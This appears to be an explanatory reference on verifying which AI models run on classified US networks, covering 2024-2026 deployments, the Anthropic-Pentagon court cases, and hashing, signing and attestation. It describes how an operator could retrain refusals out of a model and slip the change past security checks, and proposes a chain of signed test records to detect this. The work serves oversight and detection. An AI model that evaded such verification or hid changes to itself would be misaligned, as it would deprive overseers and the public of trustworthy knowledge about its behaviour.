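# Verifying AI models on classified and air-gapped government networks

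## What runs on classified networks, and what would it mean to verify it?

Verifying an AI model on a classified network means confirming that the model running there is the one that evaluators tested and officials approved. Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have installed commercial large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on networks that hold secret and top-secret information. Anyone can ask a model questions outside those networks and publish the answers, as many researchers do. To test a model on a classified network, a researcher needs a security clearance, an account and the agency's consent, as well as permission to publish the results. Other governments have similar networks, but most of the evidence comes from the American public record because it is the fullest.

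### Classification levels and air gaps

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts US government secrets into three levels by the harm that their release could do to national security: "confidential" (damage), "secret" (serious damage) and "top secret" (exceptionally grave damage). Under the need-to-know rule, a person with the right clearance can see information only if whoever holds it agrees that the person needs it. Hundreds of officials inside the agencies have the authority to decide which label applies, and the Air Force has acknowledged that they often overclassify, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. This matters for verification because the department that runs a model also decides which facts about it are secret.

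The Pentagon keeps unclassified traffic on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet, secret material on SIPRNet, and top-secret material on JWICS. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, as IBTimes UK noted in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so data enters or leaves only by controlled transfer. An auditor therefore cannot query a model on JWICS from outside the network, and a server on JWICS cannot contact a chip maker's online service to prove what it has loaded.

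Much of the computing takes place in data centers that commercial cloud companies run for the government, and the Defense Department rates these environments on a scale of Impact Levels. Impact Level 5 is the highest rating for sensitive but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers secret data. Impact Level 7 (IL7) is less clearly defined. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* described it as the rating for top-secret and other highly sensitive information, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

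### Deployments from 2024 to late 2026

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, as Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). About 10,000 people could in theory use it. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, described the model as static, meaning that it could read files users gave it but did not learn from them, so that it would not absorb secrets. This also makes the model easier to verify, because weights that never change can in principle be compared with a stored copy at any time.

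Six months later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Anthropic's model Claude was available to defense and intelligence agencies on a platform that Palantir, a defense software contractor, runs on Amazon's cloud. Palantir's environment had IL6 accreditation. The Scientific American article *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* called Claude the first large language model in classified systems "by public accounts". Microsoft had installed GPT-4 earlier, but it still had to pass the intelligence community's testing and accreditation when Manson wrote about it. Which model came first depends on whether one counts installation or approved operation.

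In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for national security customers. Agencies were already using them. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could operate in top-secret environments. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. DefenseScoop reported that Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners that also had models in classified workflows.

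This arrangement broke down in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to remove Anthropic's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup. All eight are to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use", according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that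 some of the companies were under contract and others were still settling details. The department did not say when any model would become available. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorization for classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

In an October 27 memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services are authorized on classified networks. The study is to make recommendations on "AI model management," among other topics, as MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

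Accounts differ on what has run on these networks since the summer. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said that all the work on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, had moved "months ago", and that its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On October 5 the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and repeated this to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting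 company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

Michael's later answer was narrower than the October statement. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support. The quotation deserves some caution because it comes from a reposted account of the interview, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael speaks for one side of a lawsuit, and most of the BBC's sources are anonymous. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, even on a question as basic as which company's product was running.

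### What a deployed model consists of

Knowing the company would reveal little about what is running, because a deployed model has several parts and an operator can change most of them separately. The central part is the weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, adopt a certain manner and decline certain requests. Both stages adjust the same weights. A developer that wants the model to refuse different requests from government users can train it again and ship different weights.

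A government edition is a version of a model that a developer trains or configures for government users, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic advertised that the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which an intelligence analyst would want from a tool for reading classified documents. Test results from the public edition do not automatically apply to the government edition, since the two may differ in the behavior that the tests measured.

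Other software surrounds the weights. The system prompt, which most users cannot see, is text that the model receives before every conversation and that sets its role and limits. Filters, which developers also call classifiers, are separate programs that examine requests and answers and block some of them. Tools connect the model to databases, search engines or other programs, and determine what it can reach and do.

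OpenAI's description of its classified deployment shows how much can depend on these outer parts. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it supplies no "guardrails off" models, runs its models only in the cloud, and controls a "safety stack" that includes classifiers it can update. The safeguards therefore lie partly in the weights and partly in software that OpenAI may change after approval, so the record of the approved version needs a date. The approved version is the exact weights and settings that evaluators tested and officials authorized. A filter that differs from the tested one may be an improvement the developer made openly, or it may be an undisclosed change.

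### Four claims that a check could support

Someone who says that a classified model has been verified could mean that the right weights are running. This claim about identity is the easiest of the four to state exactly, because the weights on the machine either match the approved version or they do not.

A claim about configuration covers everything else that was fixed at approval, including the system prompt, filters and tools. This claim can be false even if the weights match the approved ones. For example, an administrator could switch off a filter, and users may then get answers that the approved system would have blocked.

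A model whose files match the tested version will probably behave as it did in testing, but this isn't guaranteed. Users on a classified network work with documents and databases that evaluators may never have seen, and a model can respond to unfamiliar material in unexpected ways. Conversely, engineers often compress a model to run it on smaller machines, which changes every file but may change the answers very little. Tests of behavior can also cover only a sample of the questions users might ask.

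The last thing to verify is use, meaning what staff ask the model to do and what they do with the answers. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about use. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid, according to Scientific American. Confirming that the weights matched exactly would not have answered that question. Checking use requires access to classified requests and records of operations, and then a judgment on what the law permits. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that "whole armies of lawyers" are working on what "illegal surveillance of Americans" means. OpenAI says its deployment will let it verify independently that the Pentagon does not cross the company's red lines, but so far the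 only support for that claim is OpenAI's own statement.

This reference covers identity, configuration and behavior, which affect use mainly through refusals. If a model declines a certain kind of task, that limits its use even when no one reads the records, as long as the model stays the same.

### Protecting the operator and checking the operator

Governments already work hard to secure classified systems. Before a system goes live, an official must grant an authorization to operate, a formal decision that its security risk is acceptable. Staff hold clearances, cloud providers go through accreditation, and specialists examine software before it crosses the air gap. These measures address threats from outsiders and suppliers. For example, Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED, according to IBTimes UK, that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified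 system and differently once moved to a classified one.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk belongs to the same tradition. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September 2026, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

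In all these cases, the checks protect the operator, meaning the agency that runs the model and controls the machines, together with its contractors. The operator orders the checks and receives the results. A check on the operator itself is much harder to design, because the operator holds the administrator passwords, keeps the logs and decides who enters the building. It can replace both a file and the record of what the file used to be.

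A hypothetical case shows why someone might still want such a check. Suppose auditors test a model before an agency installs it and find that it reliably refuses to compile files on Americans because of their political views. Partly for that reason, they accept light monitoring of what the staff ask it. A year later, on the agency's instructions, a contractor trains the model on a few thousand more examples, and the refusal disappears. The new weights have the same file name and folder. Security scans find nothing because the file contains no malicious code, and the authorization to operate may well remain in force. The auditors, and any member of Congress who has read their report, continue to rely on the refusal as a safeguard.

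The agency in this story may have had a respectable motive, for example if the refusal also blocked lawful counterintelligence work. The Pentagon's position is that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose, and on that view an unexpected refusal is a defect. The appeals court cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. Verification is meant to let people who have relied on a model find out if an operator alters it, not to decide who is right about any particular refusal. Ordinary oversight of an agency is reason enough to want this, and people who fear that AI could help a small group seize power consider it especially important.

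### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Most technical proposals for such checks use three tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. If two files have the same hash, they are identical for practical purposes, but an inspector who finds different hashes can't tell from them whether the difference is trivial or serious. The inspector also needs a trustworthy reference hash to compare against. Anyone can compute one for a model whose weights are public by downloading it, but for Claude or ChatGPT the inspector depends on the developer or on whoever kept a copy of the approved version.

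A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file or a hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this holder signed exactly that data. A developer could sign a manifest, a list of every file and setting in the approved version with a hash of each, so that nobody could later edit the list unnoticed. The signature reliably shows who approved the list only if nobody else can use that person's key. If the operator holds the key, it can alter the model and sign a new manifest to match.

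Attestation is a statement about which software a machine has loaded, signed with a key inside one of the machine's chips. Unlike a signature on a delivered file, it describes what is on the machine now. Its value as a safeguard against the operator depends on whether the operator, who physically holds the chip, can access the key or feed the chip false information, and on whether anyone outside the air gap can check the result.

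## How does a model reach a classified network, and how does it come to differ from the public version?

A company trains a model and hands its files to a cloud provider or contractor. Staff move the files across the air gap, testers examine the model, and an official authorizes its use. When a newer model replaces it, most of these steps happen again. People who want to rely on a published audit need someone in this process to compare the delivered model with the audited one. The fullest public account of the process describes several other checks but no such comparison.

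That account comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude gets into the department's systems. (An appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain designation the following month, but in a separate case under a different law.) The description is based mainly on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had a reason to present the Pentagon's tests as thorough, since thorough tests would catch a company that sabotaged its own model. But the government did not rebut his description and relied on it in its own arguments, so it is reasonable evidence of how the process is meant to work for Claude. Other companies' models may go through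 a somewhat different process.

### Training and handover

A government edition starts to differ from the public model before it leaves the company. According to the order, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behavior, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Anthropic advertised that Claude Gov refuses less, and the other two layers differ as well. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

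These differences limit what an audit of commercial Claude can show about Claude Gov. The auditor's questions test the weights and the safeguards together. If a safeguard caused some of the refusals, those refusals would disappear in Claude Gov even if the weights were identical.

A dispute over the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows how little the public may learn about such changes. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with officials and its partners so that the agency could use the model in its work. The order does not explain whether Anthropic supplied different weights, relaxed a filter or rewrote an instruction. Any of these could make the CDC's model behave differently from the one outsiders can test.

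Product names do not identify the exact model either. Besides Claude Gov, Anthropic sells Claude for Government, which has its own list of models and runs through Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026). An audit that refers only to "Claude" could be about any of several models.

The government does vet the company at this stage. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months on Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. That clearance covers the company's owners, staff and premises, but not how a particular model answers. The developer runs the first tests of the model itself. Anthropic stated that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it published no results with the announcement. The company holds both the public and the government weights,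 so it could document exactly how one became the other. Any such records stay private unless the company chooses to share them or a customer demands them.

### Delivery and the air gap

Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. It has no "kill switch" afterwards, according to a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The recipient is often a cloud provider, or a contractor that rents space from one. FedScoop noted that AI companies have been entering government through cloud providers already approved under FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services. FedRAMP covers unclassified work, but the same shortcut makes sense on classified networks, because the provider has already satisfied officials about its guards, encryption and login rules. The model is then one more product in an approved environment.

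When the model arrives, an engineer would normally use a signature or a hash to check that the delivery is complete and came from the developer. This check leaves a record of which files arrived and when. It does not show that an auditor tested those files, because the developer could also sign an untested version.

The order does not describe how a model is moved onto a classified network. Agencies generally move data onto one by having an authorized person copy the files to a disk and carry it to a machine on that network, or by using a cross-domain system, a device that lets approved kinds of files pass between networks of different classification. The files are large, since a model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte at two bytes per weight.

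Security staff scan the model's files for malicious code before the transfer to the classified network, and usually again after it. This is sensible because some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. But the scans don't show whether the model will refuse a given request.

Staff also log who moved what and when, and they may hash the file before and after copying to check that no data was lost. If the two hashes match, the file on the classified side is the same as the one the sender supplied. This could be useful evidence if the log also ties the sender's file to an audited version and someone other than the operator can see the log. Transfer staff have no reason of their own to arrange either condition.

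### Government testing before approval

Before anyone approves each new Claude model for operational use, cloud providers and the department run security tests and independent evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, including the department's planned uses, and compare its behavior with "model baselines" and human responses. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise the evaluations.

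This step comes closest of any on the route to a comparison with an audited version. How close depends on the baselines, which the order does not define. If they are the answers of a version that outside auditors had tested, similar answers would be real but partial evidence that the two models behave alike. If they are the answers of the older Claude model that the new one is to replace, the comparison would show whether the replacement is at least as good. Evaluators deciding whether a tool is ready for operations would have more use for the second kind of baseline, but the public record does not show which kind the order means.

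The lawsuit also addressed, to a limited extent, how much confidence the evaluations deserve. The Pentagon argued that a new model from Anthropic could contain an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that would be hard to detect. Lin replied that the department had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a change, and had not claimed that its audit for intrusions in the Anthropic technology it already used had found any wrongdoing. She was ruling on which side had supported its case, and did not find that the tests would catch a well-hidden change. Elsewhere in the order, she accepted that many defense IT vendors could try to add unwanted functions to their systems "without detection". Both sides were arguing about sabotage by the supplier, so neither had a reason to ask whether the tests would reveal a change that the department itself had ordered.

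The launch of an unclassified service also gives some idea of how long government testing takes. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that a custom ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's platform for everyday work. In June, OpenAI expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It went live on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A former defense official said that preparing a model for the platform involves security testing with the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's IT (Military Times, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, citing Defense One).

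Nearly seven months passed between announcement and launch, but testing may not account for all of that time, and classified deployments may not take as long. According to Michael, most of the replacements for Anthropic's products had passed whatever testing they received within about six and a half months of the February order to remove those products, though some may have started earlier.

The military's ChatGPT also differs from the public one. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving the US military access to ChatGPT* called it "slightly different" and reported that the safeguards are in the model itself. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quoted the department's description of a product "tailored to warfighter needs". Neither article lists the differences. An outside researcher would have trouble establishing them even for this service, which handles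 no classified material and is available to millions of people at the department.

### What an authorization to operate covers

After the tests, a senior official decides whether the system may go live. Special Publication 800-37, the National Institute of Standards and Technology guide that federal agencies follow, describes an authorization to operate as the official's explicit acceptance of the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls.

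Three documents normally support the decision. A plan describes the system and its controls, an assessment reports whether the controls work, and a list of known weaknesses sets dates for fixing them. Typical controls govern who can log in, how the system encrypts data, which events it logs and how staff respond to an intrusion.

None of these controls covers whether the model matches its published audit, so a system can meet all of them while running a model that no outsider has examined. An official may attach conditions to an authorization, and could require the model to match a named, audited version. Without such a condition, the authorization shows only that an official accepted the security risk of the system described in the documents.

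The rules on later changes have a similar gap. Under the NIST guide, a significant change to a system can lead to a new authorization, and a change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy posture. The operator's staff make the first judgment about whether a change is significant. When an agency trains a refusal out of a model, the logins, encryption and network connections stay the same, so a security engineer could reasonably treat the change as routine, though a privacy officer might well argue that it is significant.

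### Replacement and retraining

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody can update a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one once the department has tested and approved it. This helps an inspector, since each model has clear start and end dates and should have its own test results and approval. But when a new model replaces the old one, the whole audit goes out of date, because findings about the old model do not carry over to its successor, even if users see the same product name.

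The order also describes deployed models as static, because they cannot "degrade or change on [their] own" and Anthropic cannot alter them. Neither reason rules out changes by the operator. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can train it further, which takes far less computing than the original training. An engineer can also leave the original files unchanged and add an adapter, a small extra file of weights that changes how the model answers. The Pentagon's contracts may or may not permit such changes for a particular model.

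### Editions with no public counterpart

Training by the government may become routine. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models on classified networks had not been trained on the secret documents they processed. Under the plan described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained in a data center accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

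These reports describe a plan and do not establish that any such training has taken place. Vincent's September article later mentioned "military-tuned" models, but the phrase seems to refer to the versions on GenAI.mil, which is an unclassified platform.

If the plan to train models on classified data goes ahead, officials would presumably classify the new weights, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a related concern in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*: if the whole department shared one such model, its answers could expose secrets to employees without the right clearance. If the weights were classified, no copy of the model could leave the network for auditors outside the government to test.

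Second, the developer might no longer have the reference copy. An inspector who needs the approved weights for Claude Gov can ask Anthropic. But if a contractor retrained a model inside a government data center, the developer would have the version it delivered and perhaps not the version in use. The operator might then hold both the only copy of the approved weights and the running model that an inspector has to compare with them.

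A workable verification method has to allow the classified model to differ from the public one while showing how the differences arose. Requiring the two models to be identical would avoid both problems, but it would also rule out most of what agencies want from a government edition. Analysts need a model that will read a report on a bomb plot without refusing, and training on classified documents might make it considerably better at the job.

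### A chain of references

One way to trace the running model back to one that outsiders have tested is to document every step between them. The documentation starts with the public model and its published results, followed by the audited base, which is the government edition as cleared auditors tested it before installation. Each later change adds a signed record containing hashes of the model file before and after the change, a description of the change, and the results of a fixed set of tests. The "before" hash in each record must match the "after" hash in the previous one, so removing a record from the middle leaves a visible gap.

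In the earlier hypothetical, an agency's model refuses to compile files on Americans because of their political views. Suppose auditors have 200 test requests for such files. The numbers and shortened hashes below are invented.

| Version | Hash before | Hash after | Who signs | Requests refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | none | 4f1c | Developer and public auditors | 196 |
| Government edition (audited base) | 4f1c | b27e | Developer and cleared auditors | 188 |
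| Trained on classified reports | b27e | 90d3 | Contractor and cleared testers | 185 |
| Compressed for smaller machines | 90d3 | e65a | Contractor and cleared testers | 184 |

An inspector finds that the running file has the hash e65a. The last record ends with that hash, so the inspector can follow the chain back through 90d3 and b27e to the public model. Although no two files in the chain are identical, the inspector can see who made each change and how much refusals fell at each step. In total, the model refuses 12 fewer of the 200 requests, and most of that drop happened at the developer.

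Now the contractor trains the model on a few thousand more examples and removes the refusal. The new file has the hash c118. If the contractor writes no record, the inspector finds a running file that isn't in the chain. This gives the inspector good reason to demand an explanation and a new test, though it doesn't reveal what has changed.

A more careful contractor adds a record that describes the change as "improved handling of intelligence documents", so the hashes all connect. The last column would still reveal the change, because cleared testers would find that the model refuses perhaps 9 of the 200 requests instead of 184. If the contractor both ran the tests and signed the results, it could write 184 again. The testers therefore need to be independent of whoever did the training and to have a signing key that neither the contractor nor the agency can use.

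The description of each change is harder to check than the hashes. An inspector could in principle repeat the training with the same data and check whether the weights match, but they often differ slightly because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences accumulate. The inspector would also need the classified data and a lot of computing power. Reading a sample of the training examples is easier, but the sample could easily miss a few thousand examples among millions of documents.

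Small changes can also add up. A drop of four refusals looks harmless in any one record, but twenty such drops would take the model from 184 refusals to 104. Testers should compare each new version with the audited base as well as with the one before it, and the agency should agree in advance how large a decline requires a full new audit. The records also need to cover the system prompt, the filters and any adapters, because changing one of these could remove a refusal without altering the main weights file.

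The first link in the chain is weaker for closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, because outsiders cannot compute the model file's hash themselves. The developer could still publish the hash on release day, which would make it hard for it to claim later that a different file had been the public model.

Software companies already keep signed records of how they build some ordinary programs, so the method needs no new cryptography. The cost would be mostly staff, because people with clearances would have to test the model after every retraining, and an agency that retrains often would need many of them. Lin describes how Claude is approved and mentions tests by the department and its cloud providers, but no signed history of changes. For models already on classified networks, a chain of signed records could start only with the current files, unless the developer or the agency kept earlier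 copies and can show where they came from.

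## Can the company that built the model still check it once it is installed?

The best-documented case, Anthropic's, suggests that a developer may have no access to its model after delivering it to a classified network. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon's staff ask Claude, and it would not find out if a contractor retrained the model. These facts became public because the Pentagon accused the company of having too much access. With access, the developer would be an obvious candidate to check the model, because it keeps the original weights and knows from its own tests how the model should answer.

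### The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the company refused, his department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense contracts. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not call the model insecure. He announced the designation on February 27. Emil Michael made the technical case for it afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2.

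Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during military operations. He also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", in which new data from Anthropic would make the model worse. If he had been right, Anthropic could probably have checked the model too, since a company that can alter a running model can usually inspect it.

Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said under oath that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The company also cannot see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records for them.

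The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account on August 27. Judge Lin found that nothing in the department's record explained, even in outline, how a back door would work. By then the government had backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's failure to rebut Ramasamy is strong evidence on this point, because the department could examine its own machines for a connection to Anthropic and had every reason to show any it found.

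Lin set the designation aside. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that the law Hegseth had used did not apply to the company. That law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, deals with sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

### Training as a form of control

The government then argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before handing it over. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic objected that this was "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification". But a concern about what happens before delivery doesn't depend on back doors, and the government had more success with it in the second court.

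Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Companies must bring challenges under the act directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

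Katsas, who wrote the opinion, looked at how Anthropic tries to build some of its limits into Claude's weights. For example, the company has trained Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. The majority held that this training "manipulates" the product within the meaning of the act, because it deliberately stops Claude from performing tasks that users may request. Anthropic needs no connection to the classified network to do this, since the limits are already in the model's files when it is installed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explained that the ruling therefore did not depend on any access after deployment.

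The company's motives made no difference to the majority. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also accepted Hegseth's choice to make a "clean break" rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because the act lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". According to the National Law Review's summary of her dissent, she warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike.

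The two courts reached opposite results under different laws, but they did not disagree about access. Lin found that Anthropic had none after delivery, and the majority in Washington thought the company could affect operations without it. The majority was right on the technical point that training shapes what a model does long after the trainer has left. A contractor that retrains Claude on the department's orders also gains the influence the judges attributed to Anthropic, and can remove Anthropic's limits. The words "any person" might cover that contractor too, but an agency head has to invoke the act, so it is little use against a change the agency wanted.

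The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear it, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches nearly every contractor (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change whether the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the act, but it would not let Anthropic observe a model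 on a classified network.

### What a usage policy can do without access

Lin called Anthropic's usage policy for defense work, including its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

A contract term still has some value, because government lawyers may advise staff to respect it, and a company that discovers a breach can sue or refuse to renew. But a breach is hard to discover. The company would have to hear of it from an official, a contractor or a journalist, and people who know about a classified operation can go to prison for describing it to someone without a clearance.

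The company can also ask, but asking proved risky. In his memo, Michael treated the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in the Maduro raid as a sign of hostility, complaining that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Lin noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had assured the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals court nevertheless cited a dispute over an overseas operation as one reason for the department's doubts about Claude. Suppliers that read these rulings may well decide not to ask such questions.

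Unlike a contract term, a limit trained into a model's weights can stop a user even when nobody from the company is watching, though a determined user may find a way around it. The two courts emphasized different kinds of limit. Lin wrote mainly about contract terms, while Katsas emphasized restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude. The public record doesn't establish how far Claude Gov's training makes it refuse the two prohibited uses. An auditor would need to know this before checking whether the running version has lost those refusals, because the approved version may never have had them.

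If a contractor retrained the model to remove the refusal, nothing would alert Anthropic, which could continue in good faith to vouch for a version that was no longer in use.

Anthropic also has a selfish reason to worry about this. If a retrained Claude made a disastrous mistake, the public would blame the company, which would have no way to show that the fault appeared after delivery.

Claude Gov's risk scores might help an inspector on the government's side of the air gap. An inspector who could read the scores alongside the model's answers could look for risky requests that the running version answered but the approved version would have refused. Such answers would suggest, but not prove, that the two versions differ, because the scores rate the prompts and do not identify the weights. The operator would also have to keep the scores and hand them over unedited.

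### What OpenAI and Google have agreed to

OpenAI says it has kept more control. It bases its claim that it can check the department's compliance on three parts of the February 2026 agreement: cloud-only deployment, safeguards that OpenAI maintains, and the involvement of OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI would learn something different from each.

Running the model in a data center limits where it can be used. For instance, an engineer can't easily build it into a drone that has to fly without a connection. But OpenAI can observe the model in the data center only if its staff can log in to the machines, and on a classified network the government decides who can log in.

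The safeguards include classifiers, which have to process requests to work, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's employees can read those requests. OpenAI's ability to check the model depends on whether anyone there receives the classifiers' alerts, and its public description doesn't cover this.

The cleared staff may be the most useful part of OpenAI's arrangement. An OpenAI engineer inside the network could compute a hash of the running model and compare it with the company's own record, which Anthropic cannot do. The engineer would need permission to read the model's files as well as a clearance. An engineer who found a mismatch could not freely tell colleagues without clearances or the public. OpenAI has not explained whether its staff may make this comparison, or what happens if the department asks them to leave.

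Amodei made the sharpest published criticism in a February 27 memo to his staff, which The Information later published. He called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his company, and OpenAI, a rival, was taking over the work, so his judgment of OpenAI's motives deserves little weight. His skepticism about the safeguards is harder to dismiss while the details needed to assess them remain unpublished.

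The case against Anthropic also makes OpenAI's power to update its classifiers look odd. Michael had feared that a supplier might change how a model behaves after installation. Anthropic could not do so, but OpenAI says it can change part of the system around its model. The National Law Review warned that, under the majority's reading of the act, a developer could count as a supply chain risk simply because it can push updates to a product. The department may test and approve OpenAI's updates first. But if relations soured, the department could exclude OpenAI because of the same access that the company presents as a safeguard.

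Less is public about Google's agreement, one of the eight the department announced in May. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Google's contract should contain it. That language covers what the department may do with the model, but doesn't entitle Google to monitor that use or to learn that someone has altered the weights.

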